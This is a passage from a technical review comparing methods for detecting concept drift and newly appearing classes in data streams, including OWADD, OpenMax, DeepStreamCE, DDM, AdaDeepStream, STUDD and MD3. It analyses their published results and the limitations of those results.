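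The buffer takes very little memory because it holds 1,000 numbers regardless of input size. But a frog and a corrupted photograph may have the same error, so it's impossible to tell from the error alone whether two items resemble each other. OWADD therefore tests for separation but not cohesion and, unlike MINAS, can't tell two new classes apart.

#### Results on 1,950 streams

Komorniczak generated ten streams for each of 195 combinations of settings. Each stream had 40,000 items with 50 features and began with two known classes. Komorniczak used 1,800 of the streams to test the drift alarms, varying the number of drifts (zero, two or four), the number of new classes (three, five or seven), the share of each batch that a new class made up (5% to 30%) and the separation between classes. Komorniczak used the other 150 to test whether the methods could recognize items of new classes.

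Drifts and the appearance of new classes both counted as changes. The alarms received three scores, and lower is better for all of them. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest real change, so false alarms increase it. D2 is the average distance from each real change to the nearest alarm, so missed changes increase it. For example, if changes occur in batches 50 and 150 and the only alarm is in batch 50, D1 is zero and D2 is 50 batches. The third score, R, compares the number of alarms with the number of changes.

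The table shows results for OWADD and three of the six methods it was compared with, on streams with seven new classes. CDDD compares the centres of batches, PADD applies repeated t-tests to the outputs of a neural network, and MD3 monitors how many items lie near a classifier's decision boundary.

| Detector | D1, low separation | D2, low separation | R, low separation | D1, high separation | D2, high separation | R, high separation |
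|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 3.9 | 11.8 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| CDDD | 2.6 | 17.6 | 2.56 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 1.77 |
| PADD | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.49 |
| MD3 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.30 |

CDDD had the best D1 because its few alarms were close to real changes, but it missed most of the new classes. OWADD did well when the classes were far apart, but when they were close together, it missed many changes that PADD and MD3 caught. Across all the streams, OWADD ranked first on R (statistically tied with MD3), second on D1 and third on D2.

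New classes were harder to detect than drifts, especially when they made up a small share of the batch. This is partly because the test draws errors from the whole batch. A new class with a 5% share contributes ten items to a batch of 200, so a draw of 30 errors includes, on average, only 1.5 from that class. The other 28 or so come from known classes and dilute the difference.

OWADD had the best average rank at recognizing individual items, measured by balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of known items and the share of new items that a method gets right. Its lead over ECSMiner wasn't statistically significant, and ECSMiner ran without the label updates it was designed to use.

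Separation mattered more than the choice of method. With nine new classes, OWADD flagged 41% of new items at the lowest separation and 95% at the highest, while MINAS flagged 5% and 87%. At the highest separation, OWADD also flagged 15% of the known items, so if new classes made up 1% of a stream, about 6% of the flagged items would be new.

It's unclear from these results whether OWADD can tell a new class from a known one that has drifted. It raises an alarm for both, so an operator has to rely on the flags for individual items. But the autoencoder that produces those flags doesn't adapt to drift, so after a known class drifts, it may also flag that class's items as unknown. The streams used to test recognition contained no drift, so this error couldn't have appeared in the experiment.

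### Removing the most distant items

Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, distinguish drift from new classes. They assume that drift shifts a whole class, whereas a new class adds a group of distant items and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, removing the most distant items should remove a new class from the data but leave drift visible.

The method works separately on the items that the network assigns to each class. Like reconstruction error, it gives each item one number, here the distance between the item's activations at one hidden layer and a fixed point for the class, the "radial base". For automobiles, for example, it sets this point by computing each unit's mean activation over the training automobiles and doubling the means of the most active units. This makes the distance more sensitive to changes in the units that matter most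 for automobiles.

The detector compares the distances with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It first removes the largest new distances (say, the top 20%) and cuts the training distances at the corresponding value. If the remaining distances differ, it reports drift. If they match, it compares the complete sets and reports a new class if they differ.

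Suppose the network labels 200 images as automobiles, but the 40 with the largest distances are frogs. Removing the top 20% removes every frog, so the remaining images match the training data and the method correctly reports a new class. If there are 60 frogs, 20 remain and may cause the method to falsely report drift. The operator therefore needs a rough idea of the new class's share before knowing the class exists. Shang and colleagues found that their method detected new classes best when the share removed was close to the new class's actual share.

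The method was tested on CIFAR-10, with blurred images as drift and 20 to 40 images from categories absent from training as a new class. Its accuracy was relatively high compared with four general tests for distribution change, and it ran about 100 times faster. However, maximum mean discrepancy, one of the four, detected new classes better in synthetic tests that varied the number of dimensions.

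Each test contained either drift or a new class, never both. This gap matters because the algorithm stops as soon as it finds drift and reports that there is no new class. If frogs appear on the same night that the lens cracks, it will at best report the crack. The algorithm also depends on new items lying farther from the radial base than known ones. Frogs that activate the automobile units only weakly might lie farther away, but a class that closely resembles automobiles may not.

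### Synthetic and real test streams

Detection delay and false alarms are well defined only if the evaluator knows when each change happened, which Komorniczak gives as a reason for using synthetic data. A generator also lets researchers vary one property at a time, such as the share of the new class, and produce enough streams for statistical comparisons. Without this control, it would have been hard to show how strongly the results depend on class separation.

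But synthetic classes often have the properties that the detectors assume. In one of the streams that Masud and colleagues generated, every class follows a normal distribution, so its items form a compact group. Real classes can have several separate clusters or overlap with their neighbours. ECSMiner with decision trees missed none of the new-class items in the synthetic stream, but it missed 0.2% on Forest Cover and 1.0% on the network data. It missed 8.4% and 5.9% on those two datasets when the base classifier used nearest neighbours instead.

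Many test streams built from real data are also partly artificial. Masud and colleagues rearranged Forest Cover so that two or three classes occurred in each chunk and new ones appeared at random. Li and colleagues created drift in several real collections by multiplying the feature values by 0.9 or 0.95 at chosen times. They left one collection, of Space Shuttle records, unchanged and listed the time and type of its drift as unknown. Rearranging real data preserves what the classes look like but not how they arrive, since a real new class may arrive gradually and coincide with other changes.

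The OWADD experiments covered only sudden drifts in tabular data, and Komorniczak leaves gradual changes, returning concepts and images to future work. She also tuned every method's settings for the test streams before the comparison. An operator can't tune settings for a new class that hasn't appeared yet, so performance in use could be worse than the published figures.

*Evaluation of Multiclass Novelty Detection Algorithms for Data Streams* found no agreement on how to score these methods, even when the evaluator knows every true label, partly because an algorithm may split one new class into several unnamed groups. It proposes a way to match each group to a true class. De Faria and colleagues use it to test MINAS, matching each group to the class that supplies most of its items. Under this rule, an algorithm that creates many tiny groups will have a low error even if its operator has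 to inspect hundreds of alarms, so de Faria and colleagues advise reading the error together with the number of groups.

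## Activations as evidence: DeepStreamCE

Distances between raw inputs become less informative as the number of pixels grows, so some detectors measure distances between activations instead. These detectors, including DeepStreamCE (Chambers et al., 2020), are based on the premise that a new class lies farther from the known classes in a network's activations than in the pixels. Chambers and colleagues argue that each hidden layer has learned to detect certain features, so its activations describe what an image contains and not just the colour of each pixel. A detector that uses activations can also work the same way on images, text or sensor readings.

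*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* gives another reason. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the network's scores for great white sharks and other large fish, but not for baseballs. The network can label an image "hammerhead" even when the image's scores don't match this pattern. The mismatch is a warning that may not be visible in the pixels. In one example, almost invisible changes make the network classify a photograph of a hammerhead as a scuba diver.

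The premise can fail because features that separate the known classes may not distinguish a new class from them. If a network separates airplanes from automobiles mainly by the sky in the background, a bird in flight will produce activations much like an airplane's, even if the two photographs differ in most of their pixels.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a trained network without retraining it. OpenMax works with the logits, so it represents each image by one number per known class. It prepares each class in three steps:

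1. It averages the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. It measures the distance from each of these images to the mean.
3. It fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (the top 20 in the main experiments). The fitted curve F gives the estimated probability that an image at a certain distance lies outside the class.

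When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and revises the top α of them (ten in the main experiments). From the class at rank i, with logit vᵢ and distance dᵢ, it moves the amount

vᵢ × (α − i)/α × Fᵢ(dᵢ)

to the "unknown" output. It then applies the softmax to all the outputs, including the new one. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

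For example, suppose the leading class has a logit of 10 and F is 0.9, while the runner-up has a logit of 4 and F is 0.5. OpenMax moves 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 from the leader and 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 from the runner-up. "Unknown" now has a logit of 9.7, and the two classes keep 1.9 and 2.4. If the network has 998 other classes with logits of zero, "unknown" gets a probability of about 94%. (The paper prints a formula that would move less from a class the farther away the image is, but its text describes the version given here.)

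The original test of OpenMax used AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. The test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images designed to be classified with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a threshold on softmax confidence did. It was best at rejecting the fooling images. According to the paper, OpenMax probably won't reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark.

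### How DeepStreamCE works

DeepStreamCE uses activations from more layers than OpenMax does and replaces OpenMax's single mean per class with many small clusters. Chambers and colleagues applied it to VGG16, a widely used image network, which they trained on two CIFAR-10 classes at a time with 5,000 images per class.

In the offline phase, DeepStreamCE keeps the training images that the network classifies correctly. It records the activations at eight of the network's later layers, which gives 47,104 numbers per image. It then trains an autoencoder to compress these to a code of 100 numbers. Finally, it stores the codes of each class in a separate copy of MCOD, a program that finds outliers in streams.

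In the online phase, the network labels each new image and the autoencoder compresses its activations into a code. DeepStreamCE then compares this code with the stored codes of the predicted class. For example, if the network labels a frog "automobile", DeepStreamCE checks whether the frog image's code is similar to those of the training automobiles.

The choice of layers may affect what the code describes. VGG16's layer sizes imply that more than two thirds of the 47,104 numbers come from the three earliest of the eight layers, and fewer than a tenth from the layer just before the output. An autoencoder trained on squared error gives every number the same weight, so its code may mostly describe the earlier layers. Chambers and colleagues didn't test the layers separately and left finding the best choice to future work.

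#### Micro-clusters

*Continuous Monitoring of Distance-Based Outliers over Data Streams* (Kontaki, Gounaris and colleagues, 2011) introduced micro-cluster-based continuous outlier detection (MCOD). In MCOD, an outlier is an item with fewer than k other items within distance R.

Counting the neighbours of every item would be slow, so MCOD groups nearby items into micro-clusters with a radius of R/2 and at least k + 1 members. Any two members are at most R apart, so each has at least k neighbours and can't be an outlier. MCOD only needs to count neighbours for items outside the micro-clusters, and it can skip any micro-cluster whose centre is more than 3R/2 from the item, because all its members must be more than R away.

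DeepStreamCE applies a stricter rule, accepting an image as known only if its code lies within R/2 of the centre of a micro-cluster and reporting any other image as concept evolution. Chambers and colleagues describe 3R/2 as the distance MCOD uses to define an outlier, but Kontaki and colleagues use it only to limit the search for neighbours.

The two rules can give different results. In the main experiments, R was 0.04 and k was 80. Suppose 81 training images have almost identical codes, and a new image's code lies 0.03 away from them. By MCOD's definition, the new image is normal, because it has at least 80 neighbours within 0.04. DeepStreamCE would flag it, because 0.03 is more than R/2.

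MCOD normally uses a sliding window, but DeepStreamCE sets the window to the number of training images in the class plus one, so that it compares each new image only with training images. It can therefore flag the first image of a new class, such as a frog, whereas ECSMiner needs more than 50 similar items by default. But DeepStreamCE does not test flagged images for cohesion, so it may report cars photographed through a cracked lens as a new class.

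#### Is the autoencoder equivalent to PCA?

Chambers and colleagues describe their autoencoder as equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses data along the directions in which they vary most. This would be roughly right for a purely linear autoencoder, which finds the same subspace as PCA when trained with squared error, although it may stretch or rotate the coordinates. Stretching matters because it changes distances, which DeepStreamCE compares with a fixed R.

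However, the autoencoder uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so it isn't linear. It could match PCA only if every unit in the code stayed above zero for every image. Chambers (2024), in the thesis *A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation*, notes that PCA is restricted to linear transformations, while autoencoders can also be non-linear.

The difference could hide a new class. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −1 for an automobile and −50 for a frog. PCA would keep these values far apart, but the ReLU turns both into zero.

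### The held-out-class test

Researchers can create a new class by leaving one out of training and showing it to the network later, so they know exactly which images are new. Chambers and colleagues ran eight such tests with different combinations of CIFAR-10 classes. In each run, they showed DeepStreamCE 250 images of the two known classes and 250 of the held-out class, and averaged the results over four runs.

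This design works only if the held-out class is absent from both the training data and the reference data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a test on scanned documents that did not meet this condition. The supposedly new class was memos, but the network had trained on memos and the reference data contained them. The detector's AUROC was only 0.326. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new item gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen known item, so guessing would give 0.5. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. DeepStreamCE's tests avoid this mistake because both VGG16 and the clusters used only the two known classes.

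The table shows all eight results. The last column follows from precision and recall but isn't in the paper. With equal numbers of known and new images, the share of known images flagged is recall × (1 − precision)/precision. The values are approximate because the published figures are averages.

| Known classes | New class | F-measure, DeepStreamCE | F-measure, OpenMax | New images DeepStreamCE flagged | Known images DeepStreamCE flagged |
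|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, frog | Deer | 0.698 | 0.000 | 85% | 58% |
| Airplane, automobile | Frog | 0.638 | 0.284 | 57% | 15% |
| Ship, truck | Bird | 0.531 | 0.158 | 50% | 25% |
| Airplane, truck | Deer | 0.518 | 0.081 | 51% | 26% |
| Ship, truck | Cat | 0.436 | 0.170 | 41% | 26% |
| Cat, deer | Horse | 0.357 | 0.182 | 27% | 24% |
| Airplane, ship | Bird | 0.281 | 0.206 | 19% | 17% |
| Ship, truck | Automobile | 0.088 | 0.104 | 5% | 9% |

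The F-measure is a poor measure of performance here because a detector that flagged every image would score 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Only one of the eight results is higher. In that test, where deer were the new class, DeepStreamCE flagged 85% of the deer but also 58% of the cats and frogs.

The last two columns are more informative. DeepStreamCE did best when the network knew airplanes and automobiles and the new class was frogs. It also partly separated the other animals from vehicles, unless the known classes were airplanes and ships. Chambers and colleagues picked airplanes, ships and birds for one test because their backgrounds look alike. In that test, DeepStreamCE flagged birds hardly more often than known images. When the network knew ships and trucks, DeepStreamCE flagged automobiles less often than images of the known classes.

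*Testing the Test* (2026) explains how a score can be reversed like this. Most such detectors treat an item as normal if it lies close to the reference data or in a dense region of it. If the new class overlaps the densest part of a known class, its items can look more normal than unusual members of the known classes.

#### The comparison with OpenMax

DeepStreamCE had a higher F-measure than OpenMax in seven of the eight tests. Chambers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016, but the significance test assumes the eight results are independent, and three of them share the same known classes.

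OpenMax may also have been at a disadvantage. Chambers and colleagues set α, the number of classes it revises, to 2, the maximum for a two-class network. With this setting, the published formula moves at most half of the leading class's logit to "unknown". If that logit is positive, "unknown" can tie with the leading class but never exceed it. The code they adapted may not follow the formula exactly, but OpenMax was also meant to exploit the pattern of related classes, and a two-class network has almost none.

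OpenMax seems to have failed altogether in two tests. With airplanes and trucks as the known classes, it flagged about 43% of the known images but only 8% of the deer, judging by its precision and recall. With airplanes and ships, it flagged about 48% of the known images and 23% of the birds. Outperforming OpenMax in these tests is therefore weak evidence for DeepStreamCE.

The comparison also can't confirm the original premise that activations work better than pixels, because both methods use activations. Testing that would require running the same clustering on the pixels, which Chambers and colleagues didn't do.

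Two other choices probably made the results look better than they would be in use. Chambers and colleagues removed every image of a known class that the network misclassified. Such images tend to be unusual, and *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* reports that OpenMax often rejected them, so keeping them would probably have added false positives. They also chose R and k using precision and recall on held-out classes, which an operator can't do in advance.

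DeepStreamCE's results depend heavily on MCOD's settings. Chambers and colleagues found that a smaller R raised recall, but precision fell if R was too small. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) warns that with a very low R and a high k, MCOD may form very few micro-clusters on sparse data and treat most items as anomalies. This might be why DeepStreamCE flagged so many cats and frogs, since the same R of 0.04 won't necessarily suit every network's codes.

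### When new images are rare

In the frog test, DeepStreamCE had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.565 on an even split of known and new images, which means it wrongly flagged about 15.2% of the known images. If only 100 of 10,000 images showed frogs, the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 57 correct flags and 1,505 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

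For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, DeepStreamCE could flag only about 0.6% of the known images, roughly 27 times fewer than it did.

The same calculation changes the comparison with OpenMax. In the frog test, OpenMax found only 18% of the frogs, but it flagged only 4% of the known images (its test had two known images for every new one). If 1% of the images were frogs, between 4% and 5% of the images it flagged would be frogs, a slightly higher share than for DeepStreamCE. DeepStreamCE's higher F-measure may therefore come mostly from flagging more images. Comparing the two methods at the same false-positive rate would show whether it does.

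An operator could count flags instead of acting on each one. If frogs make up 1% of the stream, the share of flagged images rises from 15.2% to 15.6%. A rise that small would take about 30,000 images to reach two standard errors. If frogs make up 10%, the share rises to 19.3%, and about 300 images would be enough. Counting doesn't solve the cracked-lens problem, though, because distorted cars could also raise the share of flagged images.

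DeepStreamCE took an average of 324 milliseconds per image, compared with 257 for OpenMax, on a machine with four graphics processors. At about three images per second, it could keep up with a slow stream but not with ordinary video. (Chambers later replaced the autoencoder with a cheaper comparison between consecutive layers.)

### Why similar classes are hard to detect

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used a small, old network trained on only two classes. But later research has helped explain why DeepStreamCE detected frogs among vehicles and failed to detect automobiles.

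One explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022. According to *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), it holds that networks recognize unknown images mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A frog has neither wheels nor wings, so it lacks many of the features a vehicle network has learned, whereas an automobile has most of the features of a truck. The paper's experiments fit the hypothesis, because unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect when resized, which keeps their overall structure, than when cropped.

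*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss items whose novelty lies in features the network doesn't represent well.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed images of dogs to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes them. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean and gives less weight to directions in which known images already vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

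Li and colleagues identify two causes of such failures. Sometimes the embeddings of new and known images are indistinguishable, so no detector that uses only those embeddings can tell them apart. In other cases the embeddings differ in only a few directions, and random variation in the others hides the difference. When they used images of the new classes to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of new images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

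DeepStreamCE could have both problems. Its autoencoder keeps whatever helps reconstruct the activations of known images, which may not include the directions in which a new class differs. Using earlier layers might recover details that the last layers have discarded, but it would also add irrelevant variation.

Balachandran measured the gap between what activations contain and what a detector can find without labels. In one test, the held-out class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware. Detectors trained without examples of it reached AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with labels for the new class reached 0.882. Balachandran summarizes the wider results as "decodable but not detectable", which is too strong for some of them. On four held-out classes of documents, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86 to 0.94 without labels, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the labelled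 classifier.

This gap is partly good news for data streams. Finding the first few examples of a new class is hard, but once an operator has confirmed some, a simple classifier trained on the same activations may find many of the rest.

### Larger networks and more layers

A network trained on many kinds of images should have more features for distinguishing a new class. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with DINOv3-L, a large pretrained image network. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the new data, its detector reached an AUROC of 94.3%. This came close to earlier results from networks fine-tuned with labels, although the detector used neither labels nor fine-tuning.

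This is much better than DeepStreamCE's 2020 results, though the datasets differ. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of known and new images follow normal distributions with equal spread. A detector with an AUROC of 94.3% could then find 56.5% of the new images while flagging about 2% of the known ones. If 1% of the stream were new, almost a quarter of the images it flagged would be new, compared with fewer than 4% for DeepStreamCE in the frog test.

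However, a large pretrained network was probably trained on images of animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so they are new only to the detector's reference data. Truly new or specialized kinds of objects could be harder to detect.

In medical imaging, detection performance can vary widely with the dataset, the network and how similar new inputs are to known ones. Rai et al. (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested networks pretrained on medical images and text. On one dataset, their method had an AUROC of 97.4% for inputs very different from the known ones but only 54.6% for similar inputs. With another pretrained network, the AUROC for similar inputs was 36.4%, which is worse than guessing. On a second dataset, the method detected similar inputs almost perfectly with both networks.

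Using a larger model doesn't remove the problem for everyday photographs either. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on ImageNet and a collection of similar images from other classes. Even a linear classifier trained on examples from both sets had an AUROC below 95%, and a detector without such examples did worse.

Researchers have also returned to DeepStreamCE's idea of combining several layers. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes a mean for each class at every hidden convolutional layer, much as OpenMax does with the logits. It compares a new image with these means and combines the similarities across layers, which requires no autoencoder or further training. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that how an image's representation changes across layers provides information beyond the final embedding, but that the benefit depends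 on the network's architecture and on how the new images differ from known ones. An operator therefore can't be sure which layers will reveal a new class before knowing what it looks like.

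## Disagreement between two models as evidence

One way to detect that a classifier has stopped working is to count its mistakes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three colleagues proposed in 2004, raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its lowest level. DDM needs the correct label of every input, which a realistic stream rarely supplies in time. Some later methods kept this kind of test but counted how often a second model disagrees with the first, which requires no labels. The hope is that two models that agree on a class they were trained on, such as cars, will disagree on a new class, such as frogs.

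### The Drift Detection Method

Let pᵢ be the share of the first i inputs that the classifier got wrong. If each answer is an independent draw, this share has a standard deviation of

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

While the stream stays the same, pᵢ should hold steady or fall, and sᵢ shrinks as inputs accumulate. DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, calls them p_min and s_min, and compares every later sum with them:

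- It gives a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min.
- It raises an alarm if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

DDM can also track disagreements instead of errors. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of the first 1,000 inputs and on 30% of the inputs after that. Then s_min is about 0.007, which puts the alarm level at about 0.071. The running disagreement rate still includes the first 1,000 inputs, so it rises slowly. The warning comes after about 28 more inputs and the alarm after about 56. If the 5% period lasts 10,000 inputs instead, the alarm level falls to about 0.057, but the alarm takes about 175 inputs because the earlier inputs hold the average down. Chambers (2024), in *A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation*, notes that DDM can miss very slow changes for a similar reason and is sensitive to noise.

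A jump to 30% assumes that the new class is common. If a new class makes up a share α of the stream, and the models disagree on a share q_new of its items and q_old of the others, the disagreement rate rises by

α(q_new − q_old)

Suppose the models disagree on 55% of frogs and 5% of vehicles. The overall disagreement rate reaches 30% only if half the inputs are frogs. If frogs start to appear after 1,000 inputs without them and make up 10% of the inputs from then on, the rate rises to 10%, and DDM takes almost 400 more inputs to raise an alarm. If they make up 1%, the rate rises to only 5.5%, which is below the alarm level, so DDM never raises an alarm, however long frogs keep appearing.

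### From DeepStreamOS to AdaDeepStream

Chambers developed two successors to DeepStreamCE, and only the second compares models. The first, DeepStreamOS (2022), still looks for outliers with MCOD but replaces the autoencoder with a much cheaper summary of the activations. It treats the activations of two consecutive layers as probability distributions p and q and computes their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

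JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m)

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. DeepStreamOS compares each layer with the next, so the 20 usable hidden layers of VGG16 give 19 numbers per image. It pads smaller layers with zeros and matches units by position, although units in different layers have no natural pairing. The numbers can still serve as a fingerprint because they are computed the same way for every image.

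DeepStreamOS took about 6 milliseconds per image, but its accuracy was less impressive. Chambers reports average F-measures between 0.66 and 0.72 on images split evenly between known and unknown, where flagging every image as unknown would score 0.667. In two of the eight groups of tests, the average was 0.667 with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that DeepStreamOS flagged every image.

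AdaDeepStream (2023) gives up outlier detection and trains a second classifier on the network's activations. It can summarize them in two ways:

- JSDL extends the DeepStreamOS summary. It computes the divergence between consecutive layers and also between each layer and the last hidden layer.
- DS-CBIR adapts a technique from image search. VGG16 arranges its convolutional layers in blocks, each of which ends in a pooling layer that shrinks the image. Every channel in a pooling layer records where one feature appears in the image. DS-CBIR takes each channel's largest activation and the corresponding values from the block's first layer, then averages them in 16 groups. It also averages the last hidden layer in 32 groups.

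The averaging in DS-CBIR keeps the list short enough for the second classifier but also mixes channels that respond to unrelated features. Chambers found DS-CBIR the more consistent of the two.

The second classifier is a Hoeffding adaptive tree. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of simple questions, such as whether the fifth number exceeds 0.3. A Hoeffding tree grows while data arrive and adds a question once it has seen enough examples to be confident that the question is a good one. AdaDeepStream first trains the tree on the summarized activations of the network's own training images, with their labels. It then processes the stream in windows of 100 images:

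1. The network labels each image, and the tree labels it from the summarized activations.
2. AdaDeepStream records 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, and passes these numbers to DDM.
3. If DDM gives a warning or an alarm, a person labels the images in that window.
4. AdaDeepStream retrains the network and the tree, so that frogs become a known class and stop causing disagreement.

The person sees only the windows in which DDM raised an alarm, which saves a lot of labelling if false alarms are rare. DDM doesn't show which of the 100 images caused the alarm or whether they belong together.

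### Imitators and uncertain inputs

The second model can learn from the first model's predictions instead of correct labels. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a "student" this way to imitate the deployed model, the "teacher". The teacher predicts a label for each of its own training inputs, and the student trains on those inputs and predictions. When the stream begins, both models label each input, and a mismatch counts as an error by the student. The student has learned to imitate the teacher only on familiar inputs, so the two may disagree on others.

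STUDD passes the mismatches to the Page–Hinkley test, an older method related to DDM. The test keeps a running total of how far each value exceeds the average so far, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point.

Both student and teacher were random forests (collections of decision trees) in the experiments, though the idea would also work with neural networks. Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 standard streams and retrained the teacher after each alarm. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a stream of flying insects with an abrupt change, a model that was never updated scored 0.56, while STUDD scored 0.79, the same as a detector with immediate access to every label. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD scored 0.02 and the detector with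 labels scored 0.31. STUDD used no more labels on that stream than the model without updates, so it can't have raised any alarms.

Of the four label-free detectors in the comparison, STUDD needed the fewest labels but had the worst average rank for kappa. A detector that raises few alarms needs little labelling but misses changes. The comparison tested for change in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting new classes.

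MD3, from *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, counts the inputs that fall near the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, these are the inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For classifiers without such a margin, MD3 trains 20 decision trees, each on a different random half of the features, and counts the inputs on which the trees' vote is 15 to 5 or closer. This version therefore also measures disagreement, but among 20 models instead of two.

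MD3 keeps a fading average of the count and compares it with the average on the training data. If the two differ by more than two standard deviations in either direction, it requests labels and retrains only if they confirm that accuracy has dropped. On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks, it requested labels for only 5% to 19% of the inputs, and its accuracy was on average about one percentage point below that of a detector with every label.

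MD3 is designed to ignore changes far from the boundary, because a known class that moves farther from it remains easy to classify. This reasoning fails for a new class. If every frog falls far inside the automobile region, the classifier confidently mislabels them all and MD3 detects no change. The MD3 paper leaves drastic changes of this kind to specialized novelty detectors such as ECSMiner. MD3 still did fairly well on Komorniczak's synthetic streams, presumably because many of the new classes there fell near a boundary.

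### Does disagreement signal a new class?

All these methods depend on q_new being larger than q_old, which isn't true in general. Two models can make the same mistake about a new class, and the formula above then gives no rise in disagreement. If they agree about frogs more often than about vehicles, the disagreement rate falls when frogs arrive, and DDM doesn't react to a fall.

Shared mistakes are a particular risk in AdaDeepStream because the tree's only input is the network's activations. If a network produces nearly the same activations for dogs and cats, as in the experiment described earlier, it will classify a dog as a cat, and a tree trained on those activations probably will too. An independent model that uses the pixels as input might distinguish them, but it would be harder to train and slower to run.

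*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* includes a synthetic test in which two models fail together. The data has two features, and the ensemble has two trees, each using one feature. When both features shifted at once, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of inputs on which the trees disagreed didn't change. The paper describes such shifts as rare in practice. That may be true of drift within known classes, but a new class can easily differ from the old ones in many features at once. The paper also describes an earlier spam filter that monitored agreement among several classifiers. Its designers added periodic checks with labels, in case most of the classifiers had begun to make the same mistake.

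The opposite problem is disagreement about familiar inputs. For one set of ten CIFAR-100 categories, Chambers reports that the network classified 82% of its training images correctly and the tree only 68%, so the two must disagree on at least 13% of those images, none of which shows anything new. Constant disagreement need not trigger an alarm, since DDM detects a rise, but a higher base rate makes the rise harder to detect. After 1,000 inputs, the alarm level is about 2.1 percentage points above a base rate of 5%, and about 3.2 points above a base rate of 13%.

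A weak tree can also cause false alarms. Suppose it confuses reptiles with small mammals and the network doesn't. If reptiles become more common, so do disagreements, although the network still labels every reptile correctly.

Chambers tested the detector by holding out different pairs of classes and training the network on the other eight. The table shows the best and worst results for CIFAR-10 and a similar contrast for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes.

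| Collection | New classes | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dog, truck | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat, deer | 0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Coat, sneaker | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sandal, sneaker | 0.22 |

Pairs of new classes from different categories, such as an animal and a vehicle, were generally easier to detect than two animals or two kinds of shoe. Chambers doesn't explain why. One possibility is that when sandals and sneakers are both missing from the training data, both models may label them as ankle boots, the only shoes left. When only sneakers are missing, the models can disagree about whether sandals or ankle boots are closer. If so, disagreement is better at revealing a new class that resembles several known classes than one that clearly resembles a single class.

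The detector was also erratic. In the preliminary tests that led Chambers to choose DDM, the same CIFAR-10 classes arrived in eight patterns. For one set of classes, the F-measure was 0 for three patterns and 1 for two others. For one set of Fashion-MNIST classes, it never exceeded 0.02. Detectors other than DDM and its close relative EDDM mostly did worse. These tests used two of the collections on which AdaDeepStream was later evaluated, so the choice of DDM may also have favoured AdaDeepStream on those collections.

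Even a correct alarm doesn't show that a new class has appeared. Chambers later used the same signal to detect drift within known classes in a third method, DeepStreamEnsemble, which compares the network with one tree for each block of layers. In its motivating example, a network has learned the class "flower" from poppies and roses, and then sunflowers arrive. The method relies on the models disagreeing about the sunflowers, even though this is drift within a known class and not concept evolution. In AdaDeepStream, the person who labels the window has to tell drift from a new class.

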